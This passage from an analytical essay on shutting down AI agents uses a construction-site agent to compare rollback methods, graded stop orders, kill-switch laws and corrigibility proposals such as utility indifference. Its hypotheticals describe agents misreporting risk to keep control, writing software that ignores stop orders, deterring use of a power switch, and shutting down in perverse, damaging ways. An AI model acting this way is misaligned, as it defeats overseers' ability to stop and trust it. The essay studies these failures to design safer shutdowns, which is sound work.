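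Some of RAC's design choices would also be dangerous on a site. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it could class the concrete pump as harmless. When a step fails, RAC first retries it and then looks for an alternative. This makes sense for booking a trip, but after a shutdown order RAC should go straight to the rollback. In the published algorithm, the rollback ends at the first compensating action that fails. The system reports the error, but a person would have to deal with everything left on the list.

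An operator may also stop an agent before it learns whether an action went through. *UndoBench* (2026) concentrates on cases where an outside system has made a change but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. If the operator stops the site agent at that point, its log will contain a steel order that the supplier may or may not have received. Sending the order again could buy the steel twice, so somebody should call the supplier. An agent that restarts from a saved state may also repeat something it can't undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

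Other researchers try to stop irreversible actions before they happen. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person grade how well each of an agent's tools can be reversed. An exact reversal can score up to 1, compensation with some loss scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score of a sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*)

The system blocks anything that scores below 0.80. In simulated customer-service tasks, it improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Most of the clear gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings. On airline tasks, the model that did best without the system fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with it. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores don't directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

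This rule would block every concrete pour on the building site, so a builder needs exceptions. Ordering steel with a 5% cancellation fee might score 0.95 and putting up props 1, but pouring concrete scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0. The five-plane architecture sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. A person could authorise each pour and decide at the same time what should happen if a shutdown order arrives midway.

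An agent shouldn't always try to get as close as possible to the starting point. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that people's preferences for how an agent should recover from harm depend on the context. Training a model on those preferences improved the agent's recoveries. The paper's 50 test scenarios are all on computers, but the finding probably carries over to buildings, where an owner may well prefer a slab with a joint in it to an empty plot.

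### Plans made to be stopped midway

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, proposed in *Abortable plans* (2016) that the agent deal with this when it makes its plan. He imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and builds microscopic, self-replicating machines to do it. A shutdown button could suspend the AI, but the machines would carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. A plan is abortable if the part already carried out, together with the abort routine, has very little impact on the world.

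One can write this as a condition on every step. Suppose the agent has completed *k* steps and then runs the abort routine for that point. Let *I*ₖ be the combined impact of the steps and the routine, and *h*ₖ the number of hours the routine takes. The plan is abortable if, for every *k*,

*I*ₖ ≤ *I*ₘₐₓ and *h*ₖ ≤ *h*ₘₐₓ

Yudkowsky asks only for "a minimum of further action", so the limit on hours is an addition. Without that limit, taking down the whole building over a month might count as an abort routine. Separately, somebody has to decide what baseline to measure the impact against.

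Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, proposes a utility function that would reward an AI for safely aborting all its earlier plans and suspending itself with its logs intact. The entry describes this as harder than getting an AI to just switch itself off, and recommends working on the simpler problem first.

Abortable plans can be slow. Suppose that pouring the slab in four sections adds three days to each floor, and that a shutdown order interrupts one pour in 500. Builders would then accept an average of 1,500 days of delay for each awkward stop they avoid. It would be much cheaper to keep an edge board, a cover and some fencing beside every pour, along with two people who know how to use them.

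A strict limit on impact also rules out some plans. The agent can't recover the concrete once it has poured a slab, so it would have to build with bolted steel or panels that can be taken apart. It couldn't demolish an old building or fell a tree. The abort routine can also be a hazard, because a fault could trigger it while people are using the building. If the agent designed the routine, the operator has to trust that it works, as with the hoist whose stop the agent wrote.

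These drawbacks seem acceptable when the effects keep growing after the agent stops. The painting machines are an extreme case, since every hour of delay leaves more of them to destroy. Software that copies itself and subagents that can start other subagents are closer to what exists now. A slab doesn't spread, so the agent doesn't need a perfect abort routine as long as somebody can make the slab safe quickly.

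### Comparing the options for the slab

Invented numbers can show how the choice depends on trust in the agent. Let a serious accident count as 1,000 points of harm, and a day's delay to the building as 2. For each option, *p* is the chance that the slab causes an accident, *L* is the value of the lost work and time, and *h* is the number of hours that the agent stays in control. Finally, *q* is the average number of serious accidents that the agent causes per hour of control. The expected harm is

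1,000 × *p* + *L* + 1,000 × *q* × *h*

In the last row of the table, the agent stops at once and a crew on call makes the slab safe by hand. The crew starts later than the agent would and works more slowly, so *p* and *L* are higher than if the agent did the work.

| Option | *p* | *L* | *h* | Harm if *q* = 0.0001 | Harm if *q* = 0.01 | Harm if *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 3% | 25 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
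| Agent makes it safe | 0.5% | 8 | 1.5 | 13.2 | 28 | 88 |
| Agent finishes the pour | 0.6% | 1 | 5 | **7.5** | 57 | 257 |
| Agent takes it down | 1% | 40 | 30 | 53 | 350 | 1,550 |
| Crew makes it safe | 1% | 12 | 0 | 22 | **22** | **22** |

If the operator trusts the agent and is only closing the site for the winter, *q* might be 0.0001, or one accident in 10,000 hours. The best choice is then to let the agent finish the pour, which gives a harm of 6 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5. Once *q* rises above about 0.0017 (one accident in 580 hours), the agent should only make the slab safe. Above 0.006 (one in 167 hours), the crew should make it safe instead.

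If no crew is available, the agent remains the better choice until *q* reaches 0.028, or one accident in 36 hours. Above that, leaving the slab alone is better, even with a 3% chance of an accident. Paying for a crew on call therefore matters most in shutdowns where nobody trusts the agent.

Taking the slab down is never the best option here, however trustworthy the agent is. Removing it could be right if the slab were defective, but even then the agent wouldn't have to do it. The crew could add more props, and a demolition company could remove the slab the following week.

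### If the agent supplies the numbers

The agent may be the operator's main source of information about the slab, even if the operator distrusts it. Suppose *q* is 0.05 and there is no crew, so the operator should leave the slab alone. The agent falsely reports that the props are slipping and that the chance of an accident is 10% instead of 3%. The loss from leaving the slab then appears to be 100 + 25 = 125 points, compared with 88 if the agent makes it safe. A careful operator who believed the report would give the agent another hour and a half of control.

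An engineer can prevent this by estimating *p* from the drawings before the pour and by fitting a few props with load gauges that don't report through the agent. The operator would then need a reading from one of those gauges, or from a person on the site, before accepting a higher value of *p* during a shutdown.

If the agent put up the props, distrust also affects *p*. A prop that is slightly out of line looks much like a sound one, and the crew would have to work near it. They should start by adding their own props, working inwards from the edge, so that nobody has to stand under concrete held up only by the agent's props.

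## Who chooses the kind of stop

The best way to leave the slab depends on how far the operator trusts the agent, so "shut down" should have a different result at a winter closure than when the agent has begun to misbehave. The designer can choose the result in advance by giving the order one fixed meaning. If there are several orders of different severity, the person giving the order chooses. Or the agent can work out for itself what the order requires.

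### One order or several

A single fixed order might end the agent's leases, leave each machine to its own controller and call out the crew. It takes effect within 81 seconds, and a night watchman can use it without knowing anything about the agent. If the controllers enforce it, the agent's honesty hardly matters. But the designer has to predict the state of the site when the order comes, and a planned closure gets the same abrupt stop as an emergency.

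People may also hesitate to give an order that spoils a day's work. Suppose a faulty agent left running does 100 points of harm, and the fixed order prevents all of it at a cost of 20. If *p* is the chance that the agent is faulty, the order is worth giving when 100 × *p* is more than 20, so when *p* is above 20%. Now add a milder order, "hold", which costs 4 points and prevents 80 points of harm. It is worth giving once *p* is above 4 / 80 = 5%. The full stop becomes the better choice only when

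100 × *p* − 20 > 80 × *p* − 4

which means above 80%. An operator who thinks there is a 10% chance that something is wrong would do nothing if she had only the one button, but with two orders she can reasonably say "hold". This assumes that a faulty agent mostly respects the milder order. If "hold" prevents only 50 points of harm, the full stop is better from 32%.

The site could have three orders:

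| Order | What the agent may still do | When its authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Finish the current lift, mind the pumps and answer questions, but start nothing new | After 4 hours, unless someone ends the hold |
| Make safe | Lower the panel, board the edge of the slab, lock up the solvent | When it has finished, or after 90 minutes |
| Stop now | Nothing | After 81 seconds at most |

The emergency stops on the machines stay separate from all three.

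If there are several kinds of stop order, the person choosing one has to judge what is wrong. A watchman who sees the crane moving oddly can't tell whether the agent has misread a sensor or somebody has taken control of it. If there is an intruder and the watchman orders "make safe", the intruder keeps the crane for up to another 90 minutes. It therefore seems sensible for an order without a level to mean "stop now". The lease server would also impose "stop now" whenever a milder order runs out of time. Any authorised person could make an order stricter alone, but relaxing one would take two people. If the site manager says "hold" and the owner says "stop now", the owner's order applies.

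"Stricter" means only that the agent has less authority. The panel is still in the air after "stop now", so the default works only if the brakes, the float switch and the crew are ready in advance.

### Letting the agent interpret the order

An agent that interprets the order can account for conditions no designer listed, such as the panel being bolted to the building at one corner, or a telehandler's arm holding up the edge of the slab. A person who just says "shut down" would then get a stop that suits the conditions on the site at the time.

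| | Speed | Knowledge it needs | If the agent is mistaken | If the agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | Immediate | The designer must foresee the state of the site | The stop is the same | The stop is the same, if controllers enforce it |
| Several orders | A few seconds to choose | The person must judge how far to trust the agent | It may make errors under the two milder orders | It can misuse a milder order until the time limit |
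| Order the agent interprets | Immediate, or minutes if it asks | The agent must know the site and the reason for the order | It may carry out the wrong kind of stop | It can pick the reading that keeps it in charge |

When the agent isn't sure, it could ask, "Panel 7 is in the air. Should I stop now, or lower it first, which takes four minutes?" Asking takes a few seconds and returns the choice to a person. But it requires a default for when nobody answers, and a faulty agent can phrase the question to steer the answer. Someone who hears that stopping now "may cause injury" will probably allow the four minutes, and perhaps another ten after that. A fixed form for the question would help, as would having "lower it first" unlock only the downward movement of that one hook.

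Some argue for leaving the choice to the agent's judgement because no list of rules covers every site. The argument for fixed rules is that an agent is more likely than usual to be faulty when someone has ordered it to shut down, so its judgement is less reliable then. Suppose an agent is faulty on one day in 1,000. The operator orders a shutdown on 90% of the faulty days, and closures, drills and false alarms lead to orders on 1% of the other days. Over 100,000 days, the operator gives 90 orders on the 100 faulty days and 999 on the 99,900 others. The agent is therefore faulty in 90 of 1,089 shutdowns, or about 8%, compared with 0.1% of all days.

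That difference can determine whether fixed rules or the agent's judgement is better. Suppose fixed rules suit the site badly in one stop out of 20, and good judgement would then prevent 40 points of harm, an average of 2 points per stop. If a faulty agent that is free to interpret the order does an extra 100 points of harm, an 8% chance of a fault adds an average of about 8 points per stop, so fixed rules are better. The date of a closure planned months ahead doesn't depend on the agent's condition, so the chance of a fault goes back to 0.1%. The average added harm is then 0.1 points, and judgement is better.

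An operator may be able to get most of the benefit of the agent's judgement without relying on it during a shutdown. If the agent already has to declare new uses of machines in advance, the operator could extend that rule to anything else a stop must take into account, such as a panel bolted at only one corner. Once a person has adjusted the controllers to match, nothing needs to be interpreted when the stop order comes. The declarations will sometimes be out of date within hours, and an earlier fault may have affected them. Still, a person can check a declaration about a telehandler by going to look at it, which is easier than assessing an agent's argument for ten more minutes with the crane.

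### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already give their models general guidance about stopping, though they didn't write it specifically for machines such as cranes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, doesn't allow models to make evading shutdown a goal. Before a model works with a lot of autonomy, the people in charge have to agree on its limits, which must include a shutdown timer or some other way for the work to end unless somebody renews it. If the model can't tell how to proceed safely, it should avoid irreversible harm, leave things roughly as the user would expect, and hand back control.

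Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to comply with a genuine instruction from the company to pause or stop an action. Claude may say that it disagrees, but it shouldn't ignore the instruction or work against it. If Claude itself has doubts about a task, the constitution says it should preferably raise them before starting, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than walk out halfway through, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

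An agent that applies the surgeon's reasoning lowers the panel before stopping, whoever decided that it should stop, while one that puts the instruction to stop first leaves the panel hanging. Putting the instruction first seems right for a company that wants to be able to halt a model it no longer trusts. The builder then has to make sure that the agent can safely stop when told to, because the model may not use its own judgment about half-finished work.

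### What laws mean by a stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying the condition in which a stop should leave things. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can use a stop button or something similar to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". This could well cover a crane, because a system that stopped by dropping its load would hardly be in a safe state. Whether it covers the slab is less clear, because the slab isn't part of the system. The provider may also never have seen the site, since the company using the system appoints the overseer. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

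California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as one in which the developer stopped training the model and stopped operating the model and any modified versions under its control. The definition did not cover copies that other companies ran themselves or anything the model had been operating. The bill required developers to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

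In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a law whose aim, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is that developers of the most powerful systems can "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill itself, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is organised differently. A company must be able to do four things:

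1. stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
4. "shut down such technology"

Since stopping inference has its own entry, the fourth item presumably requires something more, but the bill doesn't define it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. If it passed, the Department of Homeland Security would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, which might define the fourth item.

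The department must consider a separate list of graded measures when it writes the detailed rules. The list includes slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. No other American text described here explicitly provides for a handover, and this one only requires the department to consider it. Once the department has found that a serious incident has occurred, it may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could therefore order a company to stop inference without telling it to arrange a backup first.

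A measure that is mild for a chatbot can also be harsh for a machine. Suppose the agent corrects the movement of a crane's trolley twice a second while the trolley travels at 1.5 metres per second. The trolley moves 75 centimetres between corrections. If somebody slows the model to one decision every five seconds, it moves 7.5 metres. A controller that halts the crane when corrections arrive late would prevent this, but slowing the model would then have the same effect as stopping it. Moving to an earlier version is risky because that version may share the fault. OpenAI evidently feared this in July, when it stopped related models too.

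The bill's duties fall on companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A builder is very unlikely to qualify, even though the bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously by means of AI, which could include a crane. After an order, the AI company has to preserve the model's weights and operating data and, as far as practicable, notify operators and users, but nobody has to record where the panel was. Violating the emergency provisions could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and there is no separate penalty for stopping in a way that endangers people. This gives the company a reason to stop the system before asking how that would affect cranes.

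Two bills called the AI Emergency Button Act have followed. John Kennedy tried to fast-track his in the Senate on 16 September 2026. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he wanted any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, with the company, not the government, responsible for using it. Rand Paul blocked the attempt, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He was objecting to the breadth of the mandate, but his example also suggests that stopping such software could do harm if a hospital had come to rely on it. Tom Kean Jr introduced the House bill on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the national standards institute develop standards for controlling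 AI agents.

On 18 September, California's governor, Newsom, signed an executive order that revives parts of the bill he vetoed, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to say whether a kill switch is feasible. The order doesn't impose one. It also asked for recommendations on having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the switch as an "emergency shutoff" for frontier models, the most advanced ones.

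Recommendations published in November would let California officials order an immediate shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes this power as applying when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would also need verified protocols for shutting down their models, as Random Lengths News reports in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, although the company could challenge it in court. The recommendations are not binding,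 and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

Requiring the "least restrictive" measure is a sensible limit on state power, but "restrictive" here refers to the burden on the company. Blocking one customer's account restricts a developer far less than withdrawing the model everywhere, but it would still stop the crane if that customer is the building site. Officials would need to find out what the account controls before they could tell which measure does the least harm.

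In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued more technical guidance. Its advice on cutting the links between agents and their models, reported by Gulf News, amounts to a fixed order that works without the agent's cooperation. Cutting a link doesn't lower a panel or protect a slab, so on a site this advice depends on safe controllers and a crew to take over.

| Text | Status | Machinery | Work in progress | Harm caused by stopping |
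|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, through "safe state" | Unclear | Implied by "safe" |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | No | Developer considers critical infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House | Autonomous hardware is in the definition, but few of its operators have duties | Handover to a backup is an option | Department considers critical infrastructure |
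| AI Emergency Button Acts | Bills; Senate fast-track blocked | Aimed at advanced models | No provision reported | Paul's example raises it |
| California recommendations | Not binding | Aimed at models | No provision reported | Least restrictive measure |
| UK guidance | Advice | Not through cutting links alone | Not through cutting links alone | Depends on what takes over |

### When the order comes from somewhere else

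Most of these texts give the switch to the company that supplies the model, or to a government that gives that company orders. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should press the button when AI is part of a business's software. On the building site, either might press it, but only the customer's head of IT knows about the panel. If the supplier stops the model, the thirteen copies stop receiving decisions, possibly before anyone on the site has read the notification.

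When the model goes silent, none of the builder's three orders applies, because nobody on the site has given one. The agent therefore needs a fixed response to silence, and the natural choice is to treat it as "stop now" and call out the crew automatically. Even a builder who prefers to rely on the agent's judgement needs this, since an agent without its model can't interpret anything.

ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. That was more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggers it "too aggressively or without clear standards", and advised businesses to avoid depending on one provider. A second provider's model could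 take over the site's order book within minutes, but it shouldn't take over a loaded crane until somebody has checked the load.

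## Writing shutdown into the agent's objective

Leases, spring-closed brakes and crews on call work from outside the agent, regardless of its objective. But for months before any shutdown order, the agent writes software, starts subagents and rearranges the site in whatever way scores highest under its objective. If the objective leaves out shutdown, the agent has no reason to write crane software that stops. Theorists have therefore tried to include shutdown in the objective, which means expressing its definition in numbers.

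### Two actions and an observation

In their button model, Soares and colleagues write *a*₁ for the agent's first action, *o* for the observation that shows whether someone has pressed the button, and *a*₂ for the final action. On the site, *a*₁ might be the crane software the agent wrote in the spring, *o* the arrival of a shutdown order in October, and *a*₂ whatever the agent does next.

The programmers' sorting of final actions becomes a test, Sh(*a*₂), which is true if *a*₂ counts as shutting down. After a press, the shutdown utility function is

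U_S = c_high if Sh(*a*₂) is true, and c_low otherwise

where c_high and c_low are constants and c_high is the larger.

Two constants are too few to rank the site agent's options. Suppose it can suspend its copies at once, lower the panel and then suspend them, or carry on building. If Sh accepts both kinds of suspension, they score the same and the agent has no reason to lower the panel. If Sh accepts only suspension after the panel is lowered, and the hoist has jammed, the agent gets c_low whatever it does and has no reason to stop building. The objective needs at least a third score, for a stop that is worse than the best one but much better than none.

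The final actions rank the same way whichever two constants are used, but the size of c_high affects what the agent does beforehand. If c_high is too low compared with what the agent could score by working, the agent gains by preventing the shutdown order. If it is too high, the agent gains by provoking the order, perhaps by doing something alarming with the crane. In the simplest model, Soares and colleagues set c_high to the highest score the agent could get if nobody pressed the button.

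*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same balance in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. It can also give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbies for a later press if an electric car is worth 1.5 points after the press, for an earlier one if it is worth 2.5, and not at all if it is worth exactly 2. The assembly line keeps running after the press because this U_S rewards the agent for making electric cars. U_S can describe any behaviour, so calling it a shutdown utility function doesn't guarantee that the agent shuts down.

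### Scoring what the agent built earlier

Sh depends only on *a*₂, so an agent that suspended its copies would collect c_high even if its crane software ignored the order and went on lifting panels. As with subagents, U_S therefore has to depend on *a*₁ too. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Crane software (*a*₁) | Agent suspends its copies (*a*₂) | Agent carries on (*a*₂) |
|---|---|---|
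| Stops when ordered | 0 | −1,000 |
| Ignores the order | −1,000 | −1,000 |

U_S now assigns a utility to a whole history. Such a table for the real site would need rows for the six o'clock concrete job, the purchasing subagent, and anything else the agent might start. Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. That works for an agent that only gives advice, but here the value of stopping depends on what the task has left running.

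### Why the agent writes software that ignores the order

The next step is to combine U_S with U_N, the agent's normal utility function. Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a method they adapt from Stuart Armstrong. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the method aims for an agent that wants to keep the switch working but doesn't want to prevent or cause its use.

Write v_N(*a*₁) for the score the agent expects from U_N after first action *a*₁ if nobody presses the button, and v_S(*a*₁) for the score it expects from U_S if somebody does. Under utility indifference, the agent gets U_N in the first case. In the second it gets U_S plus an adjustment:

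*f*(*a*₁) = v_N(*a*₁) − v_S(*a*₁)

After a press, the agent therefore expects v_S + *f*, which equals v_N. It expects v_N with or without a press, so it won't give up any value just to make a press more or less likely.

This goes wrong on a construction project. Suppose software that ignores a shutdown order gives v_N = 100 and v_S = −1,000. Software that stops when ordered gives v_N = 99, because it takes slightly longer to write, and v_S = 0.

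| Crane software | v_N | v_S | Adjustment *f* | Expected score if nobody presses | Expected score if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the order | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | **100** | **100** |
| Stops when ordered | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the order. The 1,000-point penalty makes no difference because the adjustment cancels it, as it would cancel a penalty of a million. This is Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper. The first action *a*₁ is worth v_N(*a*₁) with or without a press, so its average value is v_N(*a*₁) however likely a press is, and v_S doesn't affect the choice. The agent prefers the first action with the higher v_N, no matter how small the advantage or how much worse the resulting shutdown.

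The adjustment removes the agent's reason to hide the button, but it also removes the reason to build a crane that stops. Suppose there is no adjustment and the chance of a press is 10%. Software that ignores the order scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and software that stops scores 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, so the agent would write software that stops. But it would then expect 99 if nobody pressed the button and 0 if somebody did, which gives it a good reason to hide the button.

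Utility indifference also lets the agent use shutdown to avoid bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The site agent might similarly arrange for a shutdown whenever a concrete sample fails its strength test.

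### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt credit Taylor (2016) with a repair called causal indifference. The agent imagines that something outside its control settles whether the order arrives, and it weighs the two cases with a fixed number *q* between 0 and 1. It chooses the plan with the highest

*q* × E[U_N | do(no order)] + (1 − *q*) × E[U_S | do(order)]

As in the obedience condition, "do" means that the event happens regardless of its usual causes. With *q* = ½, software that ignores the order scores 50 − 500 = −450, and software that stops scores 49.5. The agent writes software that stops, because it no longer receives compensation for a bad shutdown.

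With these numbers, the agent goes back to ignoring the order if the weight *q* is above 1,000 / 1,001, or about 0.999. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* points out that a *q* very close to 1 brings back a variant of utility indifference.

The weight also determines how much an agent should give up to keep its ability to shut down, a question the 2015 paper left open. At *q* = ½, the agent will give up one point of U_N to gain one point of U_S. Suppose the crane's stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and a failure loses 1,000 points, for an expected loss of 1 point. Each test halves the chance of failure but takes away 0.2 points of building work. The agent runs two tests, because a third would gain only 0.125 points. If a failure loses a million points, it runs twelve. If it must preserve the stop "at all costs", no number of tests is enough and the agent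 never builds anything, which is the perverse instantiation that Soares and colleagues warned about. A large but finite penalty avoids this, at least when tests work this well.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce an agent they call shutdown instructable. This requires only that some obedient course of action exists at the outset, whereas utility indifference requires that the agent can obey no matter what it has built in the meantime. Their proof also assumes that the agent's best plan keeps the overseer vigilant and satisfies caution, which are strong assumptions for a site with a wet pit. In the proof, U_S penalizes every case in which the agent and its subagents have not shut down, so someone still has to define when they count as shut down.

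The method also has problems, which *two problems* explains with an invisible three-sided die. One rare roll jams the button up, another equally rare roll forces it down, and otherwise people control it as usual. The agent cares only about the two rare rolls. People's intentions have no effect on the button in those cases, so the agent acts as if those intentions didn't help predict whether the shutdown order will come. If the site manager announces that she will shut the agent down on Friday, it may still sign a contract that is profitable only if it works through the following week, and the shutdown would then leave that contract unfinished.

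The other problem arises when the button fails. If people press it and nothing happens, they will try something cruder, such as bombs in the original example or the site's main power switch. The agent cares about exactly these cases, in which the power switch would interrupt work it values. It therefore has a reason to stop people from using the switch, perhaps by persuading them that the switch is dangerous. This seems the more serious flaw, because the site relies on that switch when everything else has failed. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* traces a similar flaw to comparing the wrong cases. It proposes an agent that is indifferent between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another, so that a failed attempt to change the agent is no longer one of the alternatives.

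An agent built this way would also collect resources and postpone important decisions until it learned whether the shutdown order was coming. On the site, it could fill a yard with steel that somebody would have to deal with after the shutdown.

Holtman presents a different construction and says it meets all five of the 2015 paper's requirements for combining the two functions, including the one about subagents. He adds that a later paper of his describes an agent that meets all five but is still less open to correction than one would like. His requirements, like the originals, take U_S as the definition of shutdown behaviour.

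### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A badly written U_S produces a bad shutdown even if the agent responds correctly to the button. Arbital's entry on shutdown utility functions lists requirements for a good one. It must produce "just switch yourself off and do nothing else" in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if its utility function counted paperclips. This condition rules out trivial cases such as a rock. The function must also be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent shuts down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome directly, so a U_S that is harmless only because the crane can't reach the neighbour's house would fail.

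According to Arbital, scoring every outcome equally leaves an agent's behaviour undefined, so it is not a reliable way to make the agent do nothing. No action scores better than any other, but the agent's internal processes keep running, and what they produce might be coherent and harmful. A trolley already travelling towards the scaffold might well continue, since stopping it would score no better.

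Rewarding the agent for being off creates another problem: if nothing else counts, the agent has a reason to take every precaution against being restarted. Let U_S be the probability that the agent stays off forever. Suspending all the copies might score 0.99, because somebody could restart them by accident. Wiping the backups first might raise that to 0.995, and bricking up the data centres might raise it to 0.999. In Arbital's extreme case, before shutting down, the agent creates a subagent to take over all the matter in the universe and guard the off state forever.

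A threshold would remove the reward for extra precautions. A reader commenting on the entry suggests an objective that the agent meets if it has a greater than 99.999% chance of performing a fixed switch-off routine. Once a plan passes that mark, bricking up a data centre doesn't change its score, so the choice between a plain shutdown and a bricked-up one is undefined again. A penalty for impact could break the tie, if someone can specify what to measure impact against.

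Each of the following scores sounds sensible and has a perverse instantiation on the site:

| What U_S rewards | A high-scoring response |
|---|---|
| No chance of a restart | Wreck the data centres before suspending |
| No load in the air | Release the panel |
| No work left unfinished | Finish the building |
| No subagent running | Break into the other company's servers to stop the purchasing subagent |
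| No solvent on the site | Empty the drums down a drain |

The warning by Soares and colleagues about dangerous materials concerns the last row. Suppose U_S deducts 50 points for each of six drums still on the site and 10 for each hour that the agent stays active. Locking the drums in a store takes an hour and scores −310. Driving them to a licensed plant takes eight hours and scores −80. Emptying them into the pit takes half an hour and scores −5, the highest of the three. If the programmers added a 1,000-point penalty for solvent in the pit, the agent would pour it down the nearest drain instead, and if they also penalized that, it would dump the solvent somewhere they hadn't thought of.

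Soares and colleagues object to such patches when they discuss penalties for deceiving programmers. The agent still searches for a way around the penalty, and they consider a program that runs such a search dangerous even if it finds nothing. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. For the drums, the better design is a U_S that gives no credit for getting rid of solvent.

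More generally, it seems safer for U_S to reward the agent for carrying out a routine than for achieving a result. The list can be short, with routines such as "lower the load at this speed, then release control", and a person can test each one beforehand. This is close to the original Sh, but with one score for each routine instead of a single c_high. This approach is less flexible, since a tested routine may not suit a panel that workers have bolted at one corner. It also doesn't cover *a*₁, so U_S would still need to include whether each machine has a working stop.

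### Agents whose only goal is shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving the agent a single final goal, its own shutdown, which avoids combining two functions. People put obstacles in its way and remove them once it has done useful work. If the agent learns to do something dangerous, such as hacking, it should use that ability to reach its off switch, which people might keep in a safe that only a hacker could open. Conitzer proposes a similar arrangement with two layers of containment, where any AI that breaks out of the weaker inner layer finds a shutdown button on the other side.

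These proposals depend more on how shutdown is defined than the 2015 model does, because the agent pursues shutdown all the time, not only after an order. Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easy to define, at least compared with a goal such as human flourishing. For instance, the agent could monitor its own computing and aim to bring it below a threshold.

Under that version, the site agent reaches its goal when its copies stop running, wherever the panel is, so time spent lowering the panel only delays it. In a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues, which Gunter and colleagues summarise, the agent receives negative rewards until it reaches a "death" state that it can't leave, where the reward is zero. If the reward is −1 per minute, spending four minutes lowering the panel before stopping scores −4, and stopping at once scores 0.

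It is also unclear whose computing counts. An agent that regards each copy as a separate individual could reach its goal with twelve others still running. Goldstein and Robinson worry more about an agent that identifies with every copy or similar version and tries to destroy the world to make sure that all of itself is off. They expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build subagents that also seek shutdown, because it would have the same reasons as people to want them safe. But its reasons seem weaker than people's, because once the agent's own computing has stopped, it has nothing to lose from a purchasing subagent that keeps ordering steel.

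The goal could include the machines, but that would weaken one of the main arguments for the proposal. An agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can always count them again to be more certain, and may use more and more resources doing so. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent that has shut down can't go on checking. They add that it can hardly be mistaken in believing it has shut down, since it would have to be running to believe anything. Neither point applies to a crane, because the agent can be wrong about whether the crane is parked and can keep inspecting it for as long as the agent stays on.

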